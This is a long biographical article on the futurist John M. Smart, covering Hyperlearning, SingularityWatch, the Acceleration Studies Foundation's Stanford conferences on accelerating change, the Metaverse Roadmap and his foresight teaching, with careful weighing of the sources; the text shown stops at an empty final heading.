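# John M. Smart: futurist, founder of the Acceleration Studies Foundation and teacher of foresight

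## Who is John Smart, and what led him to study the future?

John M. Smart is an American futurist and teacher who has spent more than 25 years writing and lecturing on the future of technology, particularly machine intelligence. In 1999 he started SingularityWatch, an early website about the idea that machines will one day outthink people. He went on to lead the nonprofit Acceleration Studies Foundation, which held three conferences on accelerating change at Stanford University between 2003 and 2005. He now runs Foresight University, a small training and consulting business, and co-directs the Evo-Devo Institute, which studies how complex systems change and adapt. He still writes about AI. In March 2026, in *KCSS*, an essay for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, he likened the present transition to a chrysalis (Smart, 2026). He is not the philosopher J. J. C. Smart.

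In the history of thinking about intelligent machines, Smart is an explainer and organiser. He took up an idea that was circulating among science-fiction readers and on internet mailing lists, set up a website, a newsletter and regular meetings about it, and later built his own theory around it. According to Edge's *John Smart*, a short biographical note, SingularityWatch was the first website to offer a "fully multidisciplinary exploration" of the quickening pace of change. That claim is hard to test because it depends on what counts as "fully" multidisciplinary. Much of his early life is also hard to verify, because most of the public information about it comes from similar notes, which largely repeat one another. The main independent source for the years before 1999 is a student newspaper.

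### Three ideas

The *technological singularity* is the hypothesised point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast for people to follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, brought the idea into wide discussion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) began from the steady improvement of computer hardware over several decades. He reasoned that if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, they can soon build a more intelligent one. That machine will speed up progress, including progress in making still more intelligent machines, so each round will take less time than the last. Past the singularity, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

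Vinge thought computers were only one way to reach superhuman intelligence. Large networks might "wake up", people might merge closely enough with their computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He expected the event within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed, the hardware of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and hardware progress might level off before superhuman intelligence appeared. He quoted the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good as forerunners of the idea. Smart credited this paper with starting "the rapid spread of discussion". He did so in a SingularityWatch text that Molloy (2000), in *Re*, copied to the Extropians mailing list. In the same text, Smart disagreed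 with those who thought people of today could not understand the world after the singularity.

*Accelerating change* is the broader claim that the pace of technological change keeps rising and, in Smart's view, so does the pace of change in the universe's most complex systems. He argued for it in a talk at Stanford in May 2003, and Chou (2003) published detailed notes on the talk in *Understanding the Singularity*. Smart used the astronomer Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year, with people appearing at the end of December and science in the last seconds. He also used Moore's law, which he described as computer speed doubling every two years for the same money.

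Smart thinks some fields slow down while others accelerate. In an interview with the podcaster Steve Fisher (*Future of Systems with John Smart Part 1*), he contrasted Moore's law with "Eroom's law" (Moore spelled backwards), which holds that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of spending has halved about every nine years since 1950. He argues that work affecting human lives slows because it attracts more oversight as societies grow richer, while computing and very small-scale engineering advance quickly. A calendar like Sagan's is weak evidence of acceleration by itself, because whoever draws it up picks the milestones. The Acceleration Studies Foundation acknowledges on its website that science "has yet to validate" the processes the foundation thinks drive the acceleration.

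*Foresight* is the practice of thinking methodically about probable, possible and preferred futures in order to act better now. Smart's foundation adds a fourth kind, the futures people want to prevent. In The Futurists' interview *John Smart, CEO of Foresight University* (2023), Smart said that a futurist is anybody who talks to others about the future, while a "foresighter" has the job of analysing some part of it where uncertainty matters. An engineer who designs a building with known formulas is just doing engineering, but somebody who has to weigh an uncertain market before choosing a strategy is doing foresight, whether the horizon is ten minutes or a century.

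### Berkeley, San Diego and living systems

Smart took a bachelor's degree in business administration at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor John M. Smart*, he also has an "M.S.-equivalency in physiology and medicine" from the medical school of the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), meaning two years of medical school and the USMLE-I, the first part of the American medical licensing examination. Students usually sit it after two years of classroom science and before their hospital training. "M.S.-equivalency" is therefore an estimate that he studied about as much as a master's degree requires, not the name of a degree, and his notes list no M.D.

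Some sources omit the qualifier. The Center for Executive Education's *Faculty* page at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Smart has taught, lists only "M.S. (Physiology, UCSD)", which most readers would take for a degree. The longer wording is safer to rely on. Sources also differ on the rest of his science courses, which he took at Berkeley, San Diego and Los Angeles. Invitation to ETI's *Who We Are* page from 2005 includes them in six years of "postgraduate coursework", while the Lifeboat Foundation's note describes the courses outside medicine as "additional undergraduate work".

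It is also unclear when he studied medicine. The author note in AbeBooks' *John Smart* places his test-preparation company in a "first career" and his San Diego study in a second. If that order is right, he could have studied between the company's sale in 1996 and the start of SingularityWatch in 1999, but the notes give no dates.

Smart's studies in San Diego matter more to his later work than the credential does. By his account, he studied systems theory there under James Grier Miller, a founder of the field, who looked for principles common to all living things. According to a biographical note at World Transformed, Miller encouraged him to study evolution, development and accelerating change at many scales at once.

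Miller (1978), in *Living Systems*, had argued that life comes in seven nested levels: cell, organ, organism, group, organisation, society and supranational system. A system at any of these levels is open, meaning it takes in matter, energy and information, processes them and puts something out. To do this it relies on 19 critical subsystems, including one that reproduces the system, one that makes its decisions and one that brings in signals from outside. On this theory, the parts of a cell do the same jobs as the very different parts of a company. Miller later added the community as an eighth level.

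He wanted the theory to be testable, and his book listed 173 hypotheses that should hold across levels. Miller and Miller (1992) described the best-known test, on information overload, in *Applications of Living Systems Theory*. Researchers sent signals at an increasing rate to single nerve fibres from frogs, the optic tracts of rats, people working alone, groups of three and laboratory "organisations" of nine. At all five levels, output at first kept pace with input, then levelled off at a maximum, then fell towards zero as the system broke down. The maximum rate was lower at each higher level.

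Smart inherited this ambition. He told The Futurists that anyone who understands how living systems adapt can use that knowledge to build a good team, organisation or society. But the Millers had warned that without compatible units at each level, curves may look alike when they are not. The overload tests used bits per second. When Smart extended the search beyond living things, he borrowed a unit from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, the energy that flows each second through each gram of a system. In Chou's notes of the 2003 talk, the figure rises from 0.5 ergs for galaxies to 150,000 for human brains and about 10<sup>11</sup> for Pentium chips. A common unit makes the comparison possible, but it does not show whether one process lies behind the whole increase, and researchers cannot run overload tests on galaxies.

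### Hyperlearning

Smart's first career was in test preparation. American medical schools choose students partly by their scores on the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT), an exam that took about seven hours in the 1990s. More than 46,000 people applied for about 16,000 places for the 1995–96 academic year, according to *Students make a science out of MCAT preparations* (Srisavasdi, 1996) in the *Daily Bruin*, the student newspaper of the University of California, Los Angeles. Students were paying up to $1,000 for a preparation course.

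Smart's company in this market was Hyperlearning. In October 1996, Mukai (1996) reported in the same newspaper, in *Test prep utopia Hyperlearning to merge with Princeton Review*, that the company would merge with The Princeton Review, a national company better known for test-taking technique. Two young graduate students, Stephen Leduc of MIT and John Smart of Berkeley, had founded Hyperlearning "almost 10 years ago", or in about 1987. It now had roughly 75 percent of the MCAT market in San Diego and 45 percent in Los Angeles, and charged $895 for a course. Leduc said the course taught the science again from the beginning, while rivals offered a quick review. Classes met four days a week and rotated through the subjects.

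Three weeks later the paper printed a reply from Todd Bennett, *Students' futures are also at stake* (Bennett, 1996). He objected that Hyperlearning's MCAT division was six years old and had four founding partners. He called himself the primary founder and majority owner of the MCAT programme, which had begun in a garage. He had taught his last class there in September 1992, sold his share to the other three partners and started a rival company. He also complained that the article read like a press release and rested on "unverified statistics from one source". Bennett was a competitor with a grievance, but he was also in a position to know, so his complaint is a reason to treat the market shares as the company's own figures.

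The two starting dates can both be right, because Mukai dated the corporation and Bennett dated its MCAT programme. Smart has described the business as science tutoring as well as test preparation. According to *John Smart*, an author note from Random House Children's Books, premedical students in California had used his materials since 1990, which agrees with Bennett's six years. The different numbers of founders are harder to reconcile. Smart and Leduc could have set up the company as a pair and then started the MCAT programme with two others, but neither Mukai nor Bennett described it that way.

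The deal is better described as a sale than a merger. Smart wrote in his notes that Hyperlearning, which had 50 employees, was "sold to The Princeton Review in 1996", and Bennett, who had no reason to help Smart's reputation, also called it a sale. The companies publicly called it a merger before they had signed the papers, as Mukai noted. That word did fit the teaching side, because Paul Kanarek, who headed The Princeton Review in Orange County, told Mukai that Hyperlearning had in many respects taken over his company's MCAT courses and that its methods and teachers would largely stay. The price is not public, and Smart told Fisher only that he got "a really good exit".

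It is unclear who ran the firm. Mukai wrote that Leduc "is now president" and quoted him throughout her article, but did not quote Smart. In his own notes, Smart calls himself co-founder and chief executive. The accounts could both be true, since a company can have a president and a chief executive, and "now" may mean that the top job had recently changed hands. But no source from 1996 confirms Smart's title, and he gives no dates for it in his notes.

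According to the Random House note, he was also co-creator of the MCAT programme and Hyperlearning's medical school admissions director, and counselled about 3,000 premedical students at five University of California campuses. He drew on that experience for *Planning a Life in Medicine*, a guide for students who hope to become doctors, which Random House published in March 2005. It was his first book, although by then he had been a full-time futurist for more than five years. He had promised his website's readers a book on the singularity for the summer of 2000, but it was still unfinished at the end of 2005.

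### The turn to futurism

Smart has described how he changed careers in several interviews, including Danaylov's *John Smart* (2012) for the Singularity Weblog. The account he gave Fisher begins when he was five or six. He was bored one day and started making up stories about the future, which his parents, whom he called indulgent, would pick apart. He compares a good forecast to a Weeble, the egg-shaped 1970s toy with a weighted base. Experts knock the forecast over, but it rights itself if the trends and data support it. His examples are self-driving cars and computers that people can talk to, which he and others were predicting in the 1990s and early 2000s.

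He then started three companies, of which the third, Hyperlearning, did well. After its sale, in mid-career, he asked himself what he wanted to do and returned to what he called "my high school passion". He then found the futures programme at the University of Houston. He gave this account to a sympathetic host late in his career, and it is neater than the events were. He leaves out medical school and places the Houston degree before the start of his nonprofit, though he was still working on the degree at the end of 2005.

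Smart made an earlier and plainer statement in the SingularityWatch text that Molloy copied in September 2000. He wrote that the subject had been his full-time work for about a year and that he meant to keep at it for life. He must have written this some months before Molloy posted it, since he refers to a book due out in August 2000 as forthcoming. That places the start of his full-time work in 1999, the year he launched the site and about three years after the Hyperlearning deal. He gave his ten years in private education as the reason he wanted to teach the public about the subject. He signed the text as the teacher who ran the site and included homework for visitors.

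Smart's choice of subject was partly influenced by advice from Joseph Coates, an older futurist whom he counts among his mentors. Coates told him that anyone entering the field has to start with a client or a sector. Smart started with a topic, accelerating change, because he thought other futurists were neglecting it.

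## How did a website become the Acceleration Studies Foundation?

In its first years SingularityWatch was mainly an explanation of the singularity with an invitation to join a mailing list. In the text that Molloy copied in September 2000, Smart addressed people he called "Singularity Watchers". They did not have to believe the singularity would happen, or be happy about it, but they wanted to be ready for the social effects of ever more powerful computers. Smart offered three mailing lists. The first covered only major public events and sent at most ten messages a year. The second added major news, and the third added some minor news and could reach forty messages a year.

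Smart asked everyone to buy one book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He told slow readers to buy the audio cassette too, play it twice in the car and then skim the book while making notes. He then listed seven general books in order of priority, beginning with Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, followed by four more technical books, one each by Richard Coren and Stuart Kauffman and two by John Holland.

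He also gave investment advice, under the heading "Understanding the Singularity is Profitable". He wrote that some fields would enjoy exponential growth in productivity and that money invested in them would "consistently outperform all other market sectors". The timing was poor, because technology shares had begun a long fall in March 2000. The argument is also incomplete. When competition is strong, an industry may pass its productivity gains to customers through lower prices, leaving little for shareholders.

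The book Smart promised for the summer of 2000 was to be more ambitious than the site. He told readers that the only existing book openly about the singularity, Damien Broderick's *The Spike*, was a survey, and that his own would argue which scenarios and mechanisms mattered most. It almost certainly never appeared. He was still calling it "forthcoming" in February 2001 and had not finished it by the end of 2005. A slide in the 2003 talk that Chou recorded cites a work called *Exploring the Technological Singularity*, dated 2001, but no such title appears in the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books*, a list of Smart's publications. The closest works on the list are a brief introduction to the singularity in a 2003 collection and *The Foresight Guide*, a free online book from 2016 on a much broader subject.

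The site grew. *What is the Singularity?* (Smart, 2001) gave a longer introduction, which Kurzweil's website republished the day it came out. It traces the idea from the computer scientists of the Second World War to the 1999 books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Smart estimated that "only a few tens of thousands" of people had come across the singularity by then, mostly online. He again disagreed with those who thought the future beyond it would be incomprehensible. Yet he also wrote that people would soon lose any real grasp of a world run by computers unless they changed into something beyond their present biology, which he called "transhumanity". The two statements are consistent only if he meant that people could keep up by changing themselves.

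Edge's note calling SingularityWatch the "first website" appears to repeat Smart's own description, and nobody independent seems to have confirmed it. In the same introduction, Smart linked to many earlier writings on the singularity that were already online, including articles by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for his work on AI risk. One of the articles, by Natasha Vita-More, dates from February 1998. SingularityWatch was therefore not the first place on the web to discuss the singularity, though it may have been the first whole site to draw on so many disciplines.

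### An institute with three names

Smart began to build an organisation around the site in 2001, when he started a newsletter, *Accelerating Times*. According to the Acceleration Studies Foundation, he and Mark Finnern also started the Future Salons that year, a network of independent monthly discussion groups. Finnern managed an online community for the software company SAP. At each salon, a local thinker gave a free talk about the future, and the audience continued the discussion over dinner. Finnern founded the Bay Area salon and Smart founded the one in Los Angeles. At one point the foundation advertised meetings in ten cities. A younger colleague, Jerry Paffendorf, ran a salon in the online world Second Life.

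The Institute for Accelerating Change (IAC) came next. Chou dated it to 2002, while the foundation now gives 2003 as its founding year. The group may have begun informally and registered as a nonprofit later, but neither source includes this explanation. It existed by May 2003, when Smart was inviting audiences to join it.

Its name changed twice in the next two years. In November 2004 a blogger copied the programme of its second conference in *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004), which lists the organiser as the "Institute for the Study of Accelerating Change". The foundation's own page, also titled *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004), has almost the same sentence but with the name Acceleration Studies Foundation (ASF), so somebody probably updated it later. By the third conference, in September 2005, Smart was signing letters as president of ASF, as in the foundation's *Brief Overview* (2005).

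The move north is harder to date. The institute gave Los Angeles as its base in 2003, and a visitor to the 2004 conference still placed it there. In 2005 the contact number for sponsors had the 650 area code, which covers the peninsula south of San Francisco. Smart, the organisation's president, still lived in Los Angeles that year according to Invitation to ETI, so the organisation may well have moved before he did. *metaverse roadmap*, a blog post, cites ASF's 2007 report as published in Mountain View, in Silicon Valley.

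### Stanford, September 2003

The institute held its first Accelerating Change Conference at Stanford's Tresidder Union from 12 to 14 September 2003. Tyler Emerson, the institute's vice president, advertised it to SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, in a post titled *The World's First Singularity Conference* (Emerson, 2003). He offered the list's readers $50 off the regular price of $395. Students paid $150, and people could watch at home on DVD after the event for $99. The title was wrong by Smart's own account, since his 2001 introduction had linked to "Confronting Singularity", a conference that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, held in spring 2000. In the body of the post, Emerson claimed only that this was the first *multidisciplinary* conference on accelerating technologies.

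In July the Institute for Accelerating Change (2003) expected 250 people to attend, and another of its announcements offered 300 places. An attendee who blogged from the hall put the turnout at 300. The 24 speakers included K. Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of nanotechnology and was to describe factories that could place matter atom by atom. Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI company called Biomind, was to speak on *artificial general intelligence*, meaning machines able to think across many fields. The programme also included Bostrom, the publisher Tim O'Reilly and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson.

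The opening debate concerned Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", his claim that technological progress feeds on itself and so keeps speeding up. *Technological Acceleration* (Emerson, 2003), a press release circulated beforehand, set out the positions. Kurzweil would present data to show that many technologies had advanced at an increasing rate regardless of the economy. Michael Denton, a biologist, would reply that living proteins have properties that machines might never reproduce. Ilkka Tuomi, a scholar of innovation, would argue that people had overstated Moore's law and supported it with bad data. He also thought Kurzweil had the cause backwards, and that chips improved because users kept finding new uses for them faster than engineers could improve the technology.

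Tuomi's objection was more damaging to the institute than Denton's. Even if Denton was right about proteins, computers could keep getting faster. But if progress in chips depends on demand, it is not a law of nature and could slow whenever people run out of new uses for them.

Kurzweil was supposed to appear from Boston through a 3D telepresence lectern. According to the attendee, the link failed completely, the sound was poor, and somebody in the audience called out "technology is decelerating!" The argument went ahead anyway, with much bickering over PowerPoint graphs, though the attendee did not explain how Kurzweil took part. The attendee still found the discussions worthwhile.

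Smart and Emerson also wanted the audience to contribute. At a "Collective Intelligence" dinner, people sat at tables of eight, and each table discussed one question, such as which technologies would most improve productivity in the next five years. A volunteer from each table then reported to the room.

In its publicity, the institute treated its central claim as settled. "Our organization exists because accelerating change is a fact," Smart said in the July press release. The organisation later became more careful. On its page of staff and advisers, *ASF Governance, Change Leaders, and Workgroups*, the Acceleration Studies Foundation accepted the forecaster Theodore Modis's point that the formal study of accelerating change was "at best a 'para-science'", and said it wanted advisers who suspected that the acceleration was an illusion. The foundation hoped to recruit 100 advisers to each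 of ten boards, but the page lists about 90 in total.

### Two more conferences

The second conference ran from 5 to 7 November 2004. The programme grew to 42 speakers, but attendance was again about 300, according to *accelerating change* (2004), a post by an attendee. In his spare time, Finnern produced the conference with Smart, as he explained to colleagues at SAP in *Shai Agassi Keynote* (Finnern, 2004). SAP, his employer, was the lead sponsor, and Shai Agassi, a member of its executive board, gave a keynote.

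The themes were physical space, virtual space and the interface between them, with a debate on each. The first debate listed in the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2004 Debates* (2004) was between David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, and Brad Templeton, who chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Brin thought a more transparent society could protect freedom, because citizens could watch the powerful as well as be watched by them. Templeton doubted that transparency was the answer and asked whether people could still avoid constant surveillance. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier and Will Wright, the designer of *SimCity*, debated whether smarter interfaces would strengthen human abilities or let them waste away.

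The remaining debate was about the little-known business of selling game currencies and virtual goods for real money. Cory Ondrejka of Linden Lab, the company behind Second Life, moderated it and described the weekend in Linden Lab's *Segway v. Roomba* (2004). He recalled that Steve Salyer, whose company traded in such goods, put the business at $880 million, while two game developers on the panel objected that the trade was ruining play. Ondrejka's highlight was seeing a Segway scooter run over a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and both keep going. He had gone to the conference partly to show off Second Life, and was pleased by how often other speakers mentioned it.

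Artificial intelligence, previously one subject among many, made up half the programme at the third conference, held from 16 to 18 September 2005. The other half was *intelligence amplification*, the use of technology to make people more capable. According to the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), the organisers chose roughly equal numbers of speakers for each. Peter Norvig of Google spoke on the prospects for AI, and two language researchers, Ron Kaplan and Marti Hearst, debated whether people could hold a useful conversation with a computer by 2015.

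Vernor Vinge gave a keynote on whether the world could avoid a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump from ordinary machines to superhuman ones. According to an attendee's notes, *accelerating change* (2005), Vinge said the singularity was not certain but was the most likely non-catastrophic future for the century.

There was no fourth conference. *Accelerating Change*, the Acceleration Studies Foundation's page about the series, describes it as "on hiatus since 2005". Nobody seems to have announced the end at the time, and a biographical note from May 2006 still described Smart as co-producing an annual conference. The foundation later explained that other organisations had begun to do similar work, naming the Association of Professional Futurists, the Singularity Summit and Singularity University. Only the Summit fits the timing, since the futurists' association dates from 2002, before the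 first Stanford meeting, and Singularity University from 2008. Money may also have mattered, since the foundation boasted of charging a third to a fifth as much as its leading competitors, but it has not given that as a reason.

### Emerson and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Summit came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Emerson was running by then. SIAI had announced him as its executive director on 4 March 2004, less than six months after the first Stanford conference. SIAI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the first organisations to work on what people now call AI safety. Yudkowsky, its research fellow, was trying to work out a theory of "Friendly AI", an AI that would reliably be good for humanity.

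SIAI was tiny. In its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) was looking for donors to match gifts of up to $10,000 towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The institute planned to build a general AI itself and had two confirmed members of the development team. It had promised not to start any project that might threaten human survival until it had proof that the result would be good for everyone. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Emerson stayed until 2009. During those years SIAI started the Summit, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor.

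Several other people had ties to both ASF and SIAI. ASF's staff page lists Thiel as a supporter of its conferences. Michael Anissimov, who became SIAI's advocacy director a month after it hired Emerson, was on one of ASF's advisory boards. Goertzel was on another and later became SIAI's director of research, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*.

Smart did not found SIAI, and nothing suggests that he influenced its research. It was older than his own institute, and he had mentioned it in his 2001 introduction as Yudkowsky's "nonprofit AI venture" with Brian and Sabine Atkins. His conferences brought people interested in the singularity together in Silicon Valley, and working on the first one gave Emerson some experience he could use at the Summit. It is unclear whether Thiel came to SIAI through Smart's events.

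### The Metaverse Roadmap

Smart's foundation had meanwhile taken up the *metaverse*, a subject from its second conference. The novelist Neal Stephenson used the word in *Snow Crash* (1992) for a 3D virtual world that people enter through computers. In May 2006 ASF invited about 50 people to SRI, a research institute near Stanford, to forecast how such technology would develop. They included Doug Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, and people from Sony, Linden Lab and several smaller firms. *mapping path for 3d web* (2006), a news report that a blogger reposted, notes that many of them doubted that a 3D web would take over within ten years.

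The results came out in 2007 as the *Metaverse Roadmap*. Smart wrote its 23-page overview with Paffendorf, who was by then ASF's research director, and Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had edited the environmental website Worldchanging. Paffendorf later said that starting the project had been his idea, writing under the post *Metaverse Roadmap doc is out* on the game designer Raph Koster's blog. He cared most about connecting four technologies that people usually discussed separately.

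In *Metaverse Roadmap*, Smart, Cascio and Paffendorf arrived at the four by combining two distinctions. *Simulation* creates a world or a model of one, while *augmentation* adds information or controls to the real world. *Intimate* technology is about the user's own identity and actions, while *external* technology is about the world around the user.

| | Intimate | External |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation** | Virtual worlds | Mirror worlds |
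| **Augmentation** | Lifelogging | Augmented reality |

In a virtual world such as Second Life, people act through a digital character, or avatar. A mirror world, such as Google Earth, is a digital copy of the real one. Augmented reality lays information, such as a building's name, over what a person sees. Lifelogging means keeping a digital record of one's life. Cascio (2007), in *Metaverse Roadmap Report*, stressed that these were four perspectives on the same future, not four different worlds. The report accordingly defined the metaverse as the meeting point of physical and virtual life, a much broader idea than Stephenson's.

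The scheme is useful because it helps readers see what technologies have in common, and it does not depend on any forecast being right. The forecasts were weaker. The authors asked what share of internet users in richer countries would use a 3D avatar every week in 2016 for something other than games and entertainment. The 30 summit participants who responded estimated 50 percent, and visitors to the project's website estimated 52 percent. Both estimates were far too high, as 3D avatars were still mostly for games in 2016. The authors had warned readers that only about half of long-range technology forecasts come true.

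Many of the people involved also had a stake in the answer. Several contributing authors worked for virtual-world or games companies. Paffendorf was "futurist in residence" at one such company, Electric Sheep, whose founder, Sibley Verbeck, joined ASF's board. A panel with fewer people from the industry might have produced lower numbers, though that does not make the forecasts dishonest.

Sponsors covered the budget of roughly $100,000, and the authors asked for more money to update the roadmap regularly. ASF's list of publications includes only the 2007 edition.

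## How did he become a teacher of foresight?

While Smart was running the Stanford conferences, he was also studying at the University of Houston. The university has taught futures studies since 1975, and its *Master of Science in Foresight* page calls the course the longest-running academic foresight programme in the world. Smart's biographical notes don't give the year he graduated, but he had finished by May 2012, when Danaylov listed the degree in a profile. He later returned to teach. According to the Acceleration Studies Foundation, the first version of its graduate course on technology foresight ran in the Houston programme in the summer of 2015.

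### Professor, adviser and lecturer

Smart's highest academic rank was at the University of Advancing Technology, a small private university in Tempe, Arizona. The Lifeboat Foundation describes him as a professor there and "program champion" of the master's degree in emerging technologies. "Program champion" is not a standard academic title, but it suggests he was responsible for shaping and promoting the degree. He held both positions in 2012, but it is unclear when he started or left either.

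*Program Details*, a listing for students choosing a course, describes the degree as training in how to foresee, create and manage new technology. The degree covered six groups of technologies, from AI and robotics through energy and medicine to military and security systems.

The same university gave Smart an honorary doctorate in technology education in 2008, according to Danaylov's later profile. The profile also lists a 2011 Outstanding Faculty Award from the California Law Enforcement Command College, which trains senior police officers to plan for the future. Smart probably supplied the biography that mentions both honours, so they are best treated as his own account.

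Smart was an adviser in futures studies and forecasting at Singularity University, a private organisation in Silicon Valley that ran short courses on fast-moving technologies. Danaylov met him there in the summer of 2011. Advisers help with a programme and may speak at it, but they have looser ties to it than a professor does, and Smart's notes do not list a course of his own there.

His longest-running post is at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, the US Navy's graduate university. Its staff directory lists him under the name *Erik John Smart* as a lecturer from 2012 to the present. He belongs to the school's Center for Executive Education, which teaches senior leaders, and he concentrates on small teams. The center lists eleven military, police and security organisations for which he has lectured or run workshops since 2004, including the Army War College, the FBI Futures Working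 Group and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Smart told Fisher that in most organisations about half the people begin with threats and half with opportunities, but that in defence the first group is at least twice as large. He said people there experiment too little because mistakes can have such serious consequences. These proportions are his own impression from working with clients.

### From four types to eight skills

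In the talk at Stanford in May 2003, Smart divided futures work into four types, which Chou wrote down:

- *Exploratory* work asks what could happen.
- *Consensus-driven* work looks for a future that many parties would prefer. His examples were NATO and the United Nations.
- *Agenda-driven* work promotes the future that one person or group prefers.
- *Research-predictive* work tries to separate what is inevitable from what people can change.

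Smart considered research-predictive work the critical type for studying the singularity. He thought only "special subsets" of the future were predictable, such as the falling cost of computing. He proposed checking whether a forecast held for two or three years, and then for five to ten. This is a sensible test for a trend in computer chips, but a much weaker one for the singularity itself, which he placed more than ten years away.

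He later adopted the division of futures into probable, possible, preferred and preventable, which he now teaches as the "four Ps". The first three come from the futurist Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970). Smart says Art Shostak added the fourth in 2000.

The two schemes overlap, since exploratory work is about possible futures and research-predictive work is about probable ones. But in 2003 Smart sorted preferences by whose they were, and now he sorts them by whether people want or fear an outcome. The newer scheme is easier to use in a planning meeting, but it no longer prompts anyone to ask whose preferences are being considered.

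Smart arranges the four Ps as a pyramid with its top cut off. A team first argues about what it knows and does not know, then about its hopes and the risks to them, and only then settles on a plan. He pitches foresight to company strategists as "anything you do before strategy". He also matches the four corners to the four temperaments in David Keirsey's personality test, which is related to the Myers-Briggs test, and says they fit perfectly. The match adds little support for his model, because personality researchers have long criticised Myers-Briggs for sorting people into types when the traits it measures vary by degree.

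The eight skills extend this scheme from thinking to action. AAE Speakers Bureau's *John Smart Biography* calls them the "Eight Skills of Foresight and Action", while Smart's online textbook calls them the "Eight Skills of Adaptive Foresight". They expand a four-step cycle of learning, looking ahead, acting and reviewing, which Smart named the *do loop*. He based the name on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of the American military strategist John Boyd. Learning and reviewing are one skill each, while looking ahead and acting are three each.

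The questions below are examples for a police chief deciding whether to buy drones. The middle column follows the wording on Foresight University's website.

| Skill | What it is about | A question for the chief |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | History and present position | How did drones work out for similar forces? |
| Anticipation | Probable futures | What will drones cost in three years, and what privacy rules are likely? |
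| Innovation | Possible futures | Could drones do other jobs, or could something cheaper do this one? |
| Strategy | Preferred futures | Is the aim faster response, and how can the force avoid making residents feel watched? |
| Execution | Getting somewhere | Who will run a six-month trial? |
| Influence | Recruiting others | What would persuade the city council? |
| Relating | Sustaining the team | Will patrol officers trust the drone pilots? |
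| Reviewing | Staying on target | Did drones reach incidents as fast as the chief predicted? |

The last step depends on the second, because if the chief never wrote down how fast the drones should be, nobody can tell afterwards whether the forecast was good. Smart told Fisher that he is strong at learning and foresight but does not act and review as much as he should, "particularly review".

Smart's own example of good foresight is less convincing. He told Fisher that early in the Covid-19 pandemic Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund firm Bridgewater, gave all his strategists a short book on the influenza epidemic a century earlier and asked how similar the new one would be. Smart said the firm then invested in Zoom, diagnostics and vaccine companies before their shares rose sharply. But Bridgewater's flagship fund had lost about a fifth of its value by mid-March 2020, and Dalio said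 at the time that the firm had not known how to navigate the virus and had kept its existing positions. Looking for a historical precedent may still be good practice, but this case does not show that it helps.

Smart, a former test-preparation tutor, also teaches study technique. He recommends skimming a book a week in about the time it takes to watch a film, writing a personal index inside the cover and presenting the best ideas to colleagues in five minutes. He then suggests waiting a week before choosing which ideas to act on, and says only about half of them will still appeal by then.

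### Companies, books and a newsletter

Smart has taught outside universities through several overlapping ventures. One of the earliest was the Foresight Education and Research Network (FERN), which he discussed with Danaylov in 2012. FERN's team shares credit for his online textbook. His foundation does not list FERN among its current projects, so it may no longer operate separately.

Foresight University came next, in 2015 according to Good Foresight's *About* page and in 2016 according to Danaylov's profile. It offers training in foresight and leadership to individuals and organisations, and helps people who want to work in the field. Smart described it to Fisher as "my little consultancy" and an arm of the Evo-Devo Institute, whereas Good Foresight places both organisations under the Acceleration Studies Foundation. The difference probably matters little to a client, since so few people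 are involved.

The company's main text is *The Foresight Guide*, his free online book from 2016. According to the Acceleration Studies Foundation, it has 500 pages, and visitors can comment on each one. It covers personal habits and careers as well as forecasting methods, and includes a list of 700 leading practitioners. One chapter describes advances that could have come earlier in history, such as a printing press in ancient Greece. Another offers product ideas for entrepreneurs, including cameras that document bad driving and overnight buses with beds.

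*The Foresight Guide* is still unfinished. In it, Smart calls the guide an "alpha version" and says that three chapters are still being written. In August 2026 the contents list still marked all three as "in process". They cover startup ideas, personal AI systems and accelerating change, the subject on which he built his career as a futurist.

He did finish a printed book, *Introduction to Foresight, Executive Edition*, a 374-page paperback that Foresight University's press published in November 2021. Smart told Fisher that it took him six years with a team, and a bookseller's listing credits five contributors and two editors besides him. It is the first of two planned volumes, which share the name *The Foresight Guide* with the website. In the book, Smart and his colleagues distinguish *strategic* foresight, which improves short-term plans whatever a person's values are, from *adaptive*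 foresight, which is about the goals and habits that help people cope with any environment over the long term.

Smart's newest venture is Good Foresight, a nonprofit community he launched in May 2025 with Brian Briskey and Simeon Spearman. It offers a weekly newsletter that takes about five minutes to read, a podcast, online discussion, local salons and retreats. Smart had used the salon format in Los Angeles more than 20 years earlier. Spearman appears to be the Houston graduate of that name who, according to Hinesight, was to teach a course there in summer 2026 on using AI in foresight work.

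Good Foresight, which was inviting people to join in March 2026, now seems to be the centre of Smart's public teaching. *The Foresight Guide* is still online, and a speakers' bureau was advertising him as head of Foresight University in April 2025. It is unclear how much training the company still does. Smart has volunteered for Futurepedia, a project of the Association of Professional Futurists to build a wiki on topics such as the future of work. Members would summarise what is known and disputed about each topic. He says a separate wiki is needed because Wikipedia rejects such pages as speculation.

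### Does the training work?

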